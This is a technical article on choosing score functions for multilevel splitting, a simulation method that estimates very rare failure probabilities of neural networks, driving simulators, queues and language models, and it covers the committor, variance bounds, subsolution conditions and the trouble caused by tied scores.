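# Score functions for estimating rare neural network failures by multilevel splitting

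## What the score does in multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting is a simulation method for estimating the probability of a very rare event. It works through a series of events, each contained in the one before it and the last being the rare event itself, and multiplies their conditional probabilities. L'Ecuyer, Demers and Tuffin (2006), in *Splitting for Rare-Event Simulation*, trace it to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951 and to particle physics, where it was used to estimate how much radiation gets through an absorbing shield. Engineers later used it to study telecommunication networks and aircraft that pass too close to each other. More recently, researchers have applied it to neural networks, where the rare event is a failure, such as an image classifier mislabeling a slightly altered picture, a simulated car hitting a pedestrian, or a language model writing something harmful.

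At every stage, multilevel splitting uses a score function to pick out the samples closest to failure. The function assigns a real number to an input, a trajectory or a partial text, and the number is meant to be higher for those nearer to failure. If the score ranks samples badly, the estimate gets worse.

### Why direct sampling fails

Direct Monte Carlo estimates a failure probability P by drawing N independent samples and dividing the number of failures by N. The estimate is unbiased, and *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou and Guyader, 2014) gives its variance divided by P² as (1 − P)/(NP). The square root of this quantity is the relative standard error, which is the standard deviation of the estimate as a fraction of P. For small P it is close to 1/√(NP), where NP is the expected number of failures.

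If the failure probability is one in a million, a million samples contain one failure on average. The relative standard error of the estimate is then 100%, and about 37% of such experiments produce no failures and so give an estimate of zero. Reducing the relative standard error to 10% takes a hundred million samples.

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates this limit with a small network that classifies pairs of car trajectories as colliding or not. Formal verification, which proves whether a violation exists, had already shown that 172 of 500 safety properties could be violated. Direct Monte Carlo with 10¹⁰ samples per property found no violation for 8 of the properties with the rarest violations. Multilevel splitting with 10,000 particles found violations of all 172, and a run typically took about three seconds,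 compared with about three minutes for the direct method.

Large language models take far more computation to run than that network. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate that around a million generated responses are needed for an event of probability 10⁻⁵. They add that events this rare matter because ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, so a behaviour with a probability of 10⁻⁶ could still occur thousands of times daily.

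### The algorithm

Webb and colleagues, for example, study image classifiers. They start from a picture that the network has labelled and add random noise to it, up to a fixed limit. The network computes one number per class, called a logit, and the class with the largest logit becomes the label. Their score, the logit margin, is the largest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the original class. If the original class is "cat" with a logit of 7.1, and the next highest is "dog" with 4.3, the margin is −2.8. The margin is zero when the two logits are equal, so a failure is a margin of zero or more.

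Write s(X) for the score of a random input X and τ for the threshold that marks failure, here zero. Choose intermediate thresholds, called levels, L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = τ. An input that reaches one level has also reached all the lower ones, so the failure probability factors exactly:

P(s(X) ≥ τ) = P(s(X) ≥ L₁) × P(s(X) ≥ L₂ | s(X) ≥ L₁) × … × P(s(X) ≥ τ | s(X) ≥ L_{K−1})

Each factor can be as large as 0.1 or 0.5 even when the product is tiny, so a modest sample is enough to estimate it. Cérou and Guyader (2007) noted in *Adaptive Particle Techniques and Rare Event Estimation* that analysts often don't know the system well enough to place the levels in advance. Adaptive multilevel splitting therefore sets the levels from the scores of the current samples. A run of Webb and colleagues' version goes as follows.

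1. Draw N inputs, called particles, from the input distribution.
2. Compute the score of each.
3. Set the next level at the score that the best fraction ρ of the particles reach, say the best tenth. If that score is already above τ, use τ.
4. Record the fraction of particles at or above the level.
5. Discard the particles below the level, and refill the population to N by copying survivors at random.
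6. Move every particle with a kernel, a random-move rule that makes the copies differ again.
7. Return to step 2, until the level is τ. The product of the recorded fractions is the estimate.

The kernel in step 6 proposes a small random change to a particle and accepts or rejects it by a rule that preserves the original input distribution. It also rejects any move that would take the particle below the current level. Without the kernel's moves, the run would stall, because copying alone cannot produce a score higher than the best of the first N draws. Webb and colleagues applied 1,000 moves to each particle per round in their collision experiment.

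A case with a known answer shows the arithmetic. Let X be a single standard normal number and let failure mean X ≥ 4.6, which has probability 2.11 × 10⁻⁶. Take x − 4.6 as the score, 1,000 particles and ρ = 0.1. Apart from sampling noise, the run looks like this:

| Round | Level (score) | Fraction at or above it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.32 | 0.1 | 10⁻¹ |
| 2 | −2.27 | 0.1 | 10⁻² |
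| 3 | −1.51 | 0.1 | 10⁻³ |
| 4 | −0.88 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | −0.34 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 6 | 0 | 0.211 | 2.11 × 10⁻⁶ |

With 20 kernel moves per particle per round, the run computes about 101,000 scores. Direct Monte Carlo with 101,000 samples would produce no failures four times out of five. If the particles in each round were independent, the relative standard error of the splitting estimate would be about 22%, and direct Monte Carlo would need nearly ten million samples to match it. The error is somewhat larger in real runs because copies of the same parent stay correlated for a while.

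Choosing the fraction ρ takes judgement. For a given number of levels, the variance is smallest when all the conditional probabilities are equal. Cérou and Guyader prove that, for large N, the adaptive method is as precise as fixed levels placed this way, and they mention 3/4 as a typical fraction to keep. L'Ecuyer and colleagues arrive at e⁻², about 0.14, in an idealised calculation where every round takes the same amount of computation. Webb and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 and chose 0.1, because larger fractions biased the estimates in their tests, even though in theory they reduce the variance.

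A run may also never end if failure is impossible, because the levels keep rising without reaching τ. Webb and colleagues therefore stop the run and report zero once the running product falls below a preset floor.

### Two jobs for one function

In the run above, the score x − 4.6 defines the failure event as the set of inputs that score zero or more, and so determines which probability the method estimates. It also guides which particles the method copies in the opening rounds, before any have failed. Those choices affect how much compute the estimate takes and how reliable it is.

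Often the same function both defines the rare event and sets the intermediate levels. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimate how often a small language model ranks a chosen token (a word or piece of a word) above all others on random inputs. Their score is the chosen token's logit minus the largest logit of any other token. The event occurs when this margin reaches zero, and the intermediate levels are thresholds on the margin below zero.

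Liu and colleagues use separate functions to define failure and to steer the sampling. A learned evaluator scores the finished response, which counts as a failure if its score is at or above a threshold. The steering function is computed from the unfinished text. Their method, Weighted Ensemble, is closely related to splitting. At set points during generation, it sorts the partial texts, or prefixes, into bins, copies prefixes in sparsely filled bins and removes some from crowded ones. It adjusts the prefixes' weights so that each bin keeps its total probability. The estimate is the total weight of the finished responses that count as failures. Since only the evaluator's score determines which responses count, a poor steering function doesn't change the estimate's average, as Liu and colleagues prove for any choice of bins, but it does increase the variance.

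When a single function does both jobs, it must, at a minimum, reach its threshold τ on every failure and on no other input. Otherwise the product omits the probability of failures that score below τ or includes the probability of harmless inputs that score above it.

Bréhier and Lelièvre (2018), in *On a new class of score functions to estimate tail probabilities*, show that only half of this requirement is necessary. Every failure must still pass the threshold, but harmless cases may pass too if the run ends by multiplying the product by the share of final particles that are real failures. Their example is a random process that fails if it lies above a value a at a fixed final time. The process's current value is a natural score, with a as the threshold, but a path can cross a early and fall back before the end. A run may then finish with every particle over the threshold and no failures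 among them, so it estimates the failure probability as zero even though failure is possible. Bréhier and Lelièvre design a score that also depends on time and meets the exact requirement, so a run that reaches the threshold never returns zero.

The requirement is weak, as an extreme case makes plain. Let the score be 0 on failures and −1 on everything else. This indicator reaches its threshold exactly on failures, so it is perfectly valid. But with 1,000 particles and a failure probability of one in a million, all the particles tie at −1 in 99.9% of runs. The algorithm of Webb and colleagues would then set the level at −1, keep every particle, record a fraction of 1 and begin the next round no nearer to failure. Bréhier and Lelièvre's version stops when all particles share the lowest score, and here it would return zero. In the remaining 0.1% of runs their version would discard all the harmless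 particles at once and return the share of failures in the initial sample, which is the direct Monte Carlo estimate. Whatever a score adds to direct Monte Carlo comes from the values it takes on inputs that do not fail. (Smaller regions where the score is constant, called plateaus, cause milder trouble of the same sort.)

### One random draw, or many

The perturbed image is a single-input problem. All the randomness comes from one noise draw at the start, which determines the network's output. An exact copy of a particle would always give the same result, so the algorithm needs a kernel to vary the copies.

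In a trajectory problem, randomness enters at each time step. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes tests of this sort for self-driving cars and aircraft collision-avoidance systems. In a simulated drive, for example, each step might bring a random change in a pedestrian's pace or a random error in a sensor reading, and the failure is a collision at any point in the run. Corso and colleagues report that a common measure of danger in collision avoidance is the miss distance, the closest approach between the two parties. In the driving example, the score at each step is the negative of the distance between car and pedestrian, and the trajectory's score is the highest value reached during the run, which is zero if they collide.

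Bréhier and Lelièvre's version discards the trajectory with the lowest score. It then copies a randomly chosen survivor up to the point where the survivor's score first exceeded the discarded one, and simulates the rest afresh. The new steps use new random numbers, so the copy separates from its parent without a kernel. With n trajectories and no ties, each replacement multiplies the running estimate by 1 − 1/n. For 100 trajectories, the estimate reaches one in a million after about 1,375 replacements.

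This difference changes what can be proved about the estimate. For trajectories, Bréhier and Lelièvre cite a theorem that the estimate is right on average for any score that meets their one-sided requirement, as long as the run ends after finitely many steps. For single inputs, Webb and colleagues point out that the corresponding result assumes the kernel samples perfectly above every level and the score has a continuous distribution. Real kernels don't sample perfectly, so a score that makes good inputs hard for the kernel to reach can bias the estimate as well as make it noisier.

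The ideal score also differs between trajectories and single inputs. For trajectories it is the committor, the probability that failure will eventually occur given the present state. A car two seconds from a crossing may have a committor of 0.003, and a second later 0.2. A single input has no later states, so its committor is 1 if it fails and 0 otherwise. This is the failure indicator again, which is useless as a score, so a theory of good scores for single inputs has to start from a different definition.

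Estimating rare failures of a language model can be a trajectory problem or a single-input problem. Liu and colleagues study a trajectory problem, in which the prompt is fixed and the model samples its response one token at a time. Parulekar and Liu instead draw a random input and take the model's top-ranked next token, so the input is the only source of randomness and the problem is a single-input one.

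Terms vary by field. Statisticians such as Cérou and Guyader usually say "score function", L'Ecuyer and colleagues say "importance function", and Webb and colleagues say "property function". "Reaction coordinate" comes from the study of physical systems that linger in one state before jumping to another. Liu and colleagues use the term only for the guide, not for the evaluator that defines failure. Particles are also called replicas, walkers or chains, and adaptive multilevel splitting is also called Subset Simulation. Corso and colleagues use a "cost function" that falls as danger grows, and they define failure as a value below the threshold, so the function's sign must be changed before it can serve as a score in the sense used here.

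## What theory says when failures unfold over time

In a trajectory problem, the committor is provably the best score. Suppose each run ends when the process enters either the failure set B or a safe set A. The committor of a state x is then

q(x) = P(the process enters B before A, given that it is now at x)

The committor is the probability of reaching the failure set B before the set A from a given state. It equals 1 on B and 0 on A, and at the starting point it equals p, the failure probability to be estimated. The state must include everything that affects the future. If a failure has a deadline, the state includes the time left, and for generated text the state is the whole prefix.

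An invented example shows why the committor matters. A simulated drive is scored by the negative of the distance between car and pedestrian, and one drive in ten comes within five metres. In nearly all of these, the pedestrian is on the pavement and a collision follows with probability 10⁻¹⁰. But in one of every 100,000 drives, the car reaches the five-metre mark with the pedestrian already in the road, and a tenth of those drives end in a collision. The failure probability is therefore almost exactly 10⁻⁵ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶, nearly all of it from drives with the pedestrian in the road.

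At the five-metre mark every drive has the same score, but the committor, the chance of failing from the current state, is 10⁻¹⁰ for some and 0.1 for others. The algorithm randomly picks which survivors to copy, and only one in 10,000 is worth copying. If the score were the committor, all drives at the same level would have the same chance of failing, so it would not matter which ones the algorithm copied.

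### The variance formula

Cérou, Delyon and colleagues (2018), in *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, give the exact price of such differences. They study the same one-at-a-time replacement of trajectories as Bréhier and Lelièvre, with the estimate (1 − 1/N)^J after J replacements among N trajectories. They prove a central limit theorem: as N grows, the estimate becomes normally distributed around p with variance σ²/N, where

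σ² = p² log(1/p) + 2 ∫ Var_t(q) p_t (−dp_t)

Here t runs over the levels from the start to the failure threshold, and p_t is the probability that a trajectory reaches level t. Var_t(q) is the variance of the committor among the states in which trajectories first reach level t. The minus sign makes the integral positive, because p_t falls as t rises. Logarithms are natural.

The term p² log(1/p) remains even with a perfect score because the number of replacements is random. With p = 10⁻⁶ and N = 1,000, a run needs about 13,800 replacements, with a standard deviation of about 118 if the score is the committor. Each replacement multiplies the estimate by 0.999, so a deviation of one standard deviation changes the estimate by about 12%.

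The integral is the part that depends on the score, and it is easier to read after dividing by p². The mean committor at level t is p/p_t. Write c_t for the standard deviation of the committor at level t divided by this mean. Then

σ²/p² = log(1/p) + 2 ∫ c_t² (−dp_t)/p_t

Each stretch of levels now counts in proportion to the drop in log p_t over it, so a fall in p_t from 10⁻² to 10⁻³ counts as much as a fall from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶. If c_t were 1 everywhere, σ²/p² would be three times its minimum and the standard error about 1.7 times its minimum.

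The driving example is much worse. Suppose all drives are alike until the five-metre mark, after which the pavement drives drop out before any others. At that mark, c_t² is about 10,000, and the integral adds about 20,000 to a logarithm of 13.8.

### The best and the worst score

If the score is the committor, all states on a level have the same committor value, so Var_t(q) is zero and σ² = p² log(1/p). The same holds for any increasing function of the committor, because it ranks trajectories in the same order.

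Cérou, Delyon and colleagues also work out how bad a score can be. The committor lies between 0 and 1 and averages p/p_t at level t. Its variance is largest if every value is either 0 or 1, and is then (p/p_t)(1 − p/p_t). Putting this into the formula and integrating gives

σ² ≤ 2p(1 − p) − p² log(1/p) ≤ 2p(1 − p)

For direct Monte Carlo the corresponding variance is p(1 − p), so with the same N the worst score can give about twice the variance. This happens when each trajectory's outcome is already determined by the time it reaches a level, but the score does not reflect that outcome. The number of trajectories bound to fail then varies as it would in direct Monte Carlo, and the random copying adds about the same amount of variance.

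For p = 10⁻⁶ and N = 1,000, the formulas give:

| Method | σ²/p² | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting, committor as score | 13.8 | 0.12 |
| Splitting, distance score in the driving example | about 20,000 | 4.5 |
| Direct Monte Carlo, 1,000 samples | 1,000,000 | 32 |
| Splitting, upper bound for any score | 2,000,000 | 45 |

Direct Monte Carlo would need about 72 million trajectories to reach a relative standard error of 0.12. The table slightly favors splitting, because a splitting run also simulates the replacements, for a total of about 14,800 whole or partial trajectories. With 14,800 samples, direct Monte Carlo has a relative standard error of about 8, which is still larger than the distance score's but far smaller than the worst bound. A bad score doesn't reduce the work either, since Cérou, Delyon and colleagues show that the number of replacements is close to N log(1/p)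 for every score their theorem covers.

They point out that a bounded loss is still an advantage over importance sampling, which simulates from an altered distribution, corrects the result with weights, and can have infinite variance.

In practice, the committor is unknown. Finding it typically means solving a partial differential equation, which is harder than estimating p, since p is only the committor's value at the starting point. Users therefore have to approximate the committor or choose another score by judgement.

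### Why a bad score leaves the average right

A score that meets Bréhier and Lelièvre's one-sided requirement cannot bias a trajectory estimate, by the theorem they cite. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation: A Large Deviation Approach to Design and Analysis* (Dean and Dupuis, 2007) gives a short proof for a version with fixed levels. A single particle starts with weight 1. Whenever a particle reaches a new level, it splits into several copies, each with a share of the parent's weight. The estimate is the total weight of the copies that fail.

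The estimate would not change if particles kept splitting after entering the safe set, because the extra copies cannot fail. Every particle would then split at every level, so the numbers of copies and their weights could be drawn before simulating any movement. If the copies from each split together carry the parent's weight on average, the expected total final weight is 1. Each final particle follows a path with the same distribution as the original process, so it has failed with probability p, and the expected estimate is p.

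The splitting estimate equals the failure probability p on average, whatever the score. The score determines where trajectories split, and therefore which ones share a common past. Trajectories that share a long past tend to succeed or fail together, which raises the variance of the estimate. A single run with a bad score can therefore give an estimate far from p, usually below it.

### Why the natural score is usually not the best

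If the state is a single number that has to pass through every intermediate value, all trajectories are in the same state when they reach a given level, so any increasing score does as well as the committor. With more dimensions, trajectories can reach a level in many different states.

Garvels, van Ommeren and Kroese (2002), in *On the importance function in splitting simulation*, work out what this costs with a single intermediate level. Suppose that r trajectories reach the level independently and that R new ones start from each of their entry states. Let h(S) be the probability of reaching the target from entry state S, and let h̄ be its mean. The estimate of h̄ has variance

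[h̄(1 − h̄) + (R − 1) Var h(S)] / (rR)

Only Var h(S) depends on where the level lies. Making more copies doesn't remove this term, because the variance never falls below Var h(S)/r however large R becomes. Garvels and colleagues conclude that the level should be placed so that the chance of success is the same everywhere on it, and they extend the rule to any number of levels by induction. The rule again gives the committor, or an increasing function of it, as the score.

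One test of the rule used two queues in series, where customers served at the first queue move on to the second. The rare event is that the second queue reaches a set length before it empties. The natural score is the length of the second queue, but this leaves out the customers waiting in the first. When the first server is the bottleneck, an overflow typically begins with a build-up in the first queue, which then drains into the second, so the natural score misses the early stage of the overflow.

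For this system they could compute the committor numerically and compare the two scores directly. The committor-based score was more efficient in all nine settings, which had probabilities between about 10⁻²⁴ and 10⁻⁵². In the rarest case its relative error was 5.6%, against 39% for the natural score, and it would have reached any given precision about 690 times faster. Across the nine settings, their results imply speed-ups of about 33 to 9,200, although they describe the typical gain as 2 to 200. The largest ratios are the least certain because they depend on error estimates from very noisy natural-score runs.

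With three queues, computing the committor was no longer practical, so Garvels and colleagues estimated it by simulating the process backwards from an overflow. The estimated score was about 8 times as efficient as the natural score for a probability near 10⁻⁷ and about 80 times as efficient for one near 2 × 10⁻¹¹. It was about 370 times as efficient for a probability near 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, but they consider that natural-score run too noisy to be reliable.

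### The most likely path to failure

A few years earlier, Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues (1998), in *A Large Deviations Perspective on the Efficiency of Multilevel Splitting*, had explained the problem in terms of paths. A rare event tends to happen in its most likely way, so trajectories that fail mostly follow similar routes. If the most likely route to an intermediate level reaches it at a different point from the most likely route to failure, splitting makes its copies in the wrong place. In the driving example, runs usually reach the five-metre mark with the pedestrian on the pavement, but those that end in a collision usually have the pedestrian in the road.

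They make this precise for a family of problems in which the failure probability shrinks like e^(−γL) as a size L grows, such as the length at which a queue overflows. Take an intermediate level a fraction α of the way to failure and a state on it. Let the probability of entering the level near that state shrink like e^(−aL), and the probability of going on from there to failure like e^(−bL). No route can be more likely than failure itself, so a + b ≥ γ. For splitting to be efficient, a stronger condition must hold at every such state:

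a + 2b ≥ (2 − α)γ

Efficient here means that the second moment of the estimate, multiplied by the computing effort, shrinks at twice the rate of the probability, which is the fastest possible rate. The condition may not hold when b is small, meaning that a state is hard to enter but makes failure likely afterwards.

Glasserman and colleagues also proved what happens when the levels are wrong. Suppose that most failures pass through a region that even a large number of runs will probably miss. Then, with probability approaching one, the estimate includes only the share of p that comes from other routes. The estimator is still unbiased, but it looks biased in almost every experiment, an effect they call "apparent bias".

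Their experiment estimated the probability of a joint build-up in two queues before the system empties. Each simulation ran for 16 hours and about 12 billion transitions. When the levels did not match the most likely path, the estimates for the rarest events were orders of magnitude too low, one by five orders. In a version of the network where the levels matched the path, the estimates were much better, but the relative error still grew as the event became rarer, and one 99% confidence interval was far from the true value. They showed numerically that the efficiency condition fails in this network too. Matching the levels to the most likely path is necessary, but a less likely path that crosses a level at an unusually favourable state can still ruin the estimate.

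### The subsolution condition

These conditions can only rule out scores. Dean and Dupuis give a condition that can also certify them. The less likely the process is to move from one state to another, the more the score may rise between them. If the score rises a lot and the process makes the move easily, the algorithm makes more copies there than it needs, and their number explodes.

Formally, consider processes indexed by n whose failure probability from a state x shrinks like e^(−nW(x)). Let J(x, y) be the cost of travelling from x to y, meaning that the probability of reaching y from x before the safe set shrinks like e^(−nJ(x, y)). The levels get closer together as n grows, and each crossing produces u copies on average. Scale the score so that a particle moving from x to y produces on average e^(n[S(y) − S(x)]) copies, where S is the scaled score. (Dean and Dupuis use a function that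 falls towards failure, so their signs are reversed.) The score satisfies the condition if

S(y) ≥ 0 for every y in B, and S(y) − S(x) ≤ J(x, y) for all x and y outside A and B

The function −S is then called a subsolution, after the differential equation that W solves. Only a fraction e^(−nJ(x, y)) of the particles complete the move from x to y, and splitting multiplies those by e^(n[S(y) − S(x)]), so the inequality keeps the product of the two factors from growing exponentially. Dean and Dupuis prove that, under mild assumptions, the total number of particles grows more slowly than exponentially if and only if the score satisfies this inequality.

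The condition also determines the accuracy. Let D = −S(x₀) be the total rise of the scaled score from the starting point x₀ to the threshold, where S is zero. For equal weights, their result implies that the second moment of the estimate divided by p² grows like e^(n[W(x₀) − D]). The condition implies that D is at most W(x₀), and a score with D = W(x₀) is asymptotically optimal. A flat score has D = 0 and produces no copies, and the formula gives 1/p, the same as for direct Monte Carlo.

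The driving example shows how much efficiency a poor score can lose. The car reaches the five-metre mark with probability about 10⁻¹, and reaches it with the pedestrian in the road with probability about 10⁻⁵. The probability of a collision is then about 10⁻¹ if the pedestrian is in the road and 10⁻¹⁰ if the pedestrian is on the pavement. Measured in powers of ten, a score based on distance alone can therefore rise by at most 1 before the mark and 1 after it, so D is 2, whereas the failure has probability about 10⁻⁶. The relative second moment is about 10⁶⁻² = 10⁴, compared with 10⁶ for direct Monte Carlo. Making the score steeper, so that it rises by the full 6, would break the condition. A single drive that reached the mark with the pedestrian in the road would then produce about 100,000 copies, of which about 10,000 would collide.

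### The small-noise result

The adaptive algorithm keeps N fixed, so the number of particles cannot explode and a bad score shows up only in the variance. Cérou, Martel and Rousset (2022), in *Fluctuations of Rare Event Simulation with Monte Carlo Splitting in the Small Noise Asymptotics*, calculate how large that variance becomes. They study systems that random noise of strength ε pushes towards failure, with failure probabilities that shrink exponentially as ε goes to zero. They start from the central limit theorem above and show that σ²/p² grows like e^(Loss/ε), where Loss is the largest value over all levels l of

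Loss(l) = 2J(x₀, B) − min_z [J_l(x₀, z) + 2J(z, B)] − J(x₀, l)

J is again the cost of travel, now for weak noise, and J(x₀, l) is the smallest cost of reaching any state on level l. The minimum runs over the states z on the level, and J_l(x₀, z) is the cost of reaching z without going above the level. The cost of continuing from z to B, J(z, B), is doubled because a variance depends on the square of the committor. At the five-metre mark, the driving example gives 2 × 6 − min(1 + 2 × 10, 5 + 2 × 1) − 1 = 4, the same exponent as for the best distance score under the subsolution condition.

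Cérou, Martel and Rousset separate the loss into two non-negative parts. The first measures how easily "typical but unuseful" trajectories reach the level, at states from which failure is unlikely. The second comes from "lucky" trajectories, which reach the level at states from which failure is more likely than from the state where the best route crosses it. In the driving example, the loss of 4 comes entirely from the first part, because the best route to a collision already goes through the most dangerous state on the level.

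The loss is zero if every level has one state that is both the easiest to reach from the start and the easiest to fail from. This is a much weaker requirement than knowing the committor at every state. It is also weaker than Dean and Dupuis's condition, because the inequality need only hold for paths that begin at the starting point or end in the failure set, and the score may be rescaled to satisfy it. But the result depends on the starting point, so a score that works from one initial condition may do badly from another.

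### What the limits leave open for a finite N

All the variance results for the adaptive algorithm assume that N goes to infinity. In the driving example with 1,000 particles, the expected number of drives that reach the five-metre mark with the pedestrian in the road is 0.1. About nine runs in ten would contain no such drive, and their estimates would be near 10⁻¹¹, which is five orders of magnitude too low. The relative standard error of 4.5 in the table comes mostly from the remaining one run in ten, so it could not be guessed from the other nine. The normal approximation becomes reasonable only when N is large enough for each run to contain several such drives. An average of ten per run would take N = 100,000.

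Cérou, Martel and Rousset acknowledge this limit. Their analysis takes N to infinity before the noise goes to zero, and they describe the behaviour at fixed N as an open problem. They add that the variance reflects rare overestimates and does not show how far below p a typical run falls. A loss of zero also means only that the relative variance does not grow exponentially, so it could still include a constant factor of 1,000.

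Cérou, Delyon and colleagues prove that, for any number of particles N, the mean squared error of the estimate is at most 6/N. For N = 1,000, this caps the standard error at about 0.077. If the failure probability p is 10⁻⁶, that cap is 77,000 times p, and lowering it to a tenth of p would take 6 × 10¹⁴ particles.

The central limit theorem requires that the process move continuously, that its noise carry it past a level as soon as it touches that level, and that its chance of failing stay above some positive floor for every state on the starting level. Smooth diffusions, which are continuous processes under constant random forcing, satisfy these conditions if the score is smooth and the noise acts in the direction the score rises. A driving simulator with discrete time steps, or a language model that adds one token at a time, can jump over levels and produce ties. The estimate stays unbiased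 in such cases, but the variance formula is only a guide.

A user can't calculate the formula beforehand either, since it contains the committor. Cérou, Martel and Rousset suggest estimating it from a finished run. The score affects their variance formula only through the places where trajectories first reach each level, so a run with one score could in principle predict the variance under another. They leave this to future work. Because such a prediction would rely on the first run's trajectories, it would leave out any route to failure that the run missed.

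## When a single input is tested: ordering, flat stretches and jumps

For a single input, the committor is just the failure indicator, so the variance formula for trajectories does not help in choosing a score. The theory for this case starts from the fact that the algorithm uses little of the information in the score.

### Only the order counts

The algorithm of Webb and colleagues uses the scores only to set the level and to reject kernel moves that fall below it, and both steps depend only on which of two scores is larger. Suppose a user replaces the score s with g(s) and the threshold τ with g(τ), where g is any strictly increasing function, such as one that multiplies a logit margin by ten or cubes it. With the same random numbers, the same particles survive every round, the kernel accepts the same moves and the estimate is identical.

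Splitting with fixed levels depends on the scale of the score. Suppose a user places levels at margins of −3, −2, −1 and 0, then cubes the margin without changing the levels. The levels now correspond to original margins of −1.44, −1.26, −1 and 0, so the first conditional probability is much smaller than intended. The scale also affects kernels that take steps along the gradient of the score, because doubling the score doubles the step unless the kernel normalises the gradient. Even an adaptive method depends slightly on the scale if it sets the level halfway between two scores instead of at one of them. Rounding can also stop a strictly increasing function from being strictly increasing when computed, because it can merge different values, as it does with softmax probabilities very close to 1.

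### The variance under perfect sampling

Guyader, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber (2011), in *Simulation and Estimation of Extreme Quantiles and Extreme Probabilities*, analyse a version that discards only the lowest-scoring particle in each round. They assume its replacement is drawn independently from all inputs that score above it. No real kernel achieves this, so they call their version idealized. Their only other assumption is that the score has a continuous distribution, so two independent particles never tie.

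Let Y = s(X) be the score of a random input, and let Λ(y) = −log P(Y > y). Λ rises from 0 at the lowest score to −log p at the failure threshold. Because Y has a continuous distribution, P(Y > y) evaluated at y = Y is uniform between 0 and 1, so Λ(Y) has an exponential distribution with mean 1.

The algorithm would run identically on Λ(Y), because Λ preserves the order of the scores. The N particles start with independent exponential values of mean 1, and the smallest, which is exponential with mean 1/N, becomes the level. Because exponential variables are memoryless, each surviving particle exceeds the level by an amount that is again exponential with mean 1, and so does the replacement. Every round therefore repeats the first from a higher starting point, and the levels form a Poisson process with rate N on the Λ scale. The run ends at −log p, so the number of replacements M has a Poisson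 distribution with mean −N log p.

The estimate is (1 − 1/N)^M. For a Poisson variable with mean λ, the average of z^M is e^(λ(z−1)). Setting z = 1 − 1/N gives an average of exactly p, and setting z = (1 − 1/N)² gives the variance:

Var/p² = p^(−1/N) − 1 ≈ log(1/p)/N

This formula does not include the score or the number of input dimensions. For p = 10⁻⁶ and N = 1,000, the relative standard error is 12%, the same as for trajectories with the committor as the score. The choice of score matters more for trajectories because a copied trajectory starts from its parent's state and inherits its chance of failing, whereas a perfectly sampled replacement input inherits nothing from another input.

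*Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) extends the result to versions that discard the k lowest particles at a time. The estimate is unbiased for every k, and k = 1 gives the smallest variance when N is large. In the normal-distribution example from the first section, with 1,000 particles and 20 kernel moves per replacement, discarding one particle at a time would cut the ideal error from 22% to 11%, but it would compute about 262,000 scores instead of 101,000. The paper also shows that the score needs a continuous distribution only below the threshold, so all failures may share one value. The proof replaces the threshold value a with a/U for each failure, where U is a random number between 0 and 1, which spreads the failures out without changing the run.

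### What perfect sampling hides

The theorem's result depends heavily on the assumption of perfect sampling. In an invented example, every misclassified image has a score of zero, and every correctly classified image has a negative score that rises with its brightness. The scores below zero have a continuous distribution, so the theorem applies, and the ideal error is the same as for the logit margin. But once the level is high, perfect sampling means drawing from a mixture of very bright images and misclassified images of any brightness. A kernel that makes small changes to very bright images will rarely produce a dark misclassified image. In practice, the levels would rise slowly as the sampled images became brighter, and the run would find only failures that happen to be bright, or none.

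Guyader and colleagues also derive a confidence interval from the Poisson law. For an estimate of 10⁻⁶ with 1,000 particles, the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. The interval's width depends only on the estimate and N, so it is just as narrow even when the kernel has missed most of the failures.

Guyader and colleagues' own test shows that a real kernel can come close to the ideal. They estimated how often a detector wrongly finds a digital watermark, a hidden ownership mark, in an unmarked file. The score is the absolute correlation between a 20-dimensional random vector and a secret direction. A score above 0.95 is a false alarm, which has an exact probability of 4.7 × 10⁻¹¹. With 20 kernel moves per replacement, the spread of the estimates over 100 runs matched the formula with as few as 10 particles. They call this an extremely regular case and say that others will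 surely go less well.

Their kernel adds Gaussian noise of size σ to a particle and rescales it. If σ is too small, the copy stays near its parent, and if it is too large, the kernel rejects almost every move. They suggest reducing σ by about 10% when fewer than about 20% of moves are accepted. In the watermark test, a fixed σ of 0.3 worked throughout. The particles lie close to a sphere of radius 4.5, and even the region scoring above the last level is about 1.5 from its axis to its edge, five times the size of a move. The score determines the shape of that region, so a score whose high values lie in thin slivers or disconnected regions would leave far less room for moves, even if the ideal variance were identical.

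### Flat stretches

The theory does not hold when inputs have tied scores, even if sampling is perfect. Ties arise when the score is a count, when it has an upper or lower limit, or when the system's output is the same for a whole set of inputs.

Suppose that 950 of 1,000 particles share the lowest score and the other 50 have distinct higher scores. With ρ = 0.1, Webb and colleagues' algorithm sets the level at the score of the 100th-best particle, which is the shared lowest score because only 50 particles score higher. The algorithm then keeps every particle and records a fraction of 1, as it does with the failure indicator.

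The level can rise only when at least 100 particles lie above the plateau. If the particles were independent, this would happen about once in ten billion rounds. The rule that stops a run when the running product falls to its floor doesn't help, because each stuck round multiplies the product by 1. If the kernel mixes poorly, random copying might eventually put 100 particles above the plateau. The recorded fraction would then be at least 0.1, twice the true probability of 0.05.

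The version that discards one particle at a time makes a different error if it treats tied particles as distinct. At each step it discards one of them as the lowest and multiplies the estimate by 0.999. If every replacement must score strictly higher, the plateau is empty after 950 replacements. By then the estimate has been multiplied by 0.999^950, or about 0.39, when the right factor is 0.05. The formula allows for some replacements soon becoming the lowest and being discarded in turn, which slows the climb. No replacement can be the lowest while tied particles remain, so the particles climb faster than the formula assumes.

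If replacements may also land on the plateau, 19 out of 20 do. Clearing it then takes about 19,000 replacements, which multiplies the estimate by about 5.5 × 10⁻⁹, a factor nine million times too small. Adding particles corrects neither error. If the plateau holds a share f of the probability, the correct factor is 1 − f. As particles are added, the factor instead approaches e^(−f) when replacements must land above the plateau and e^(−f/(1−f)) when they may land on it. The first is always too high and the second always too low.

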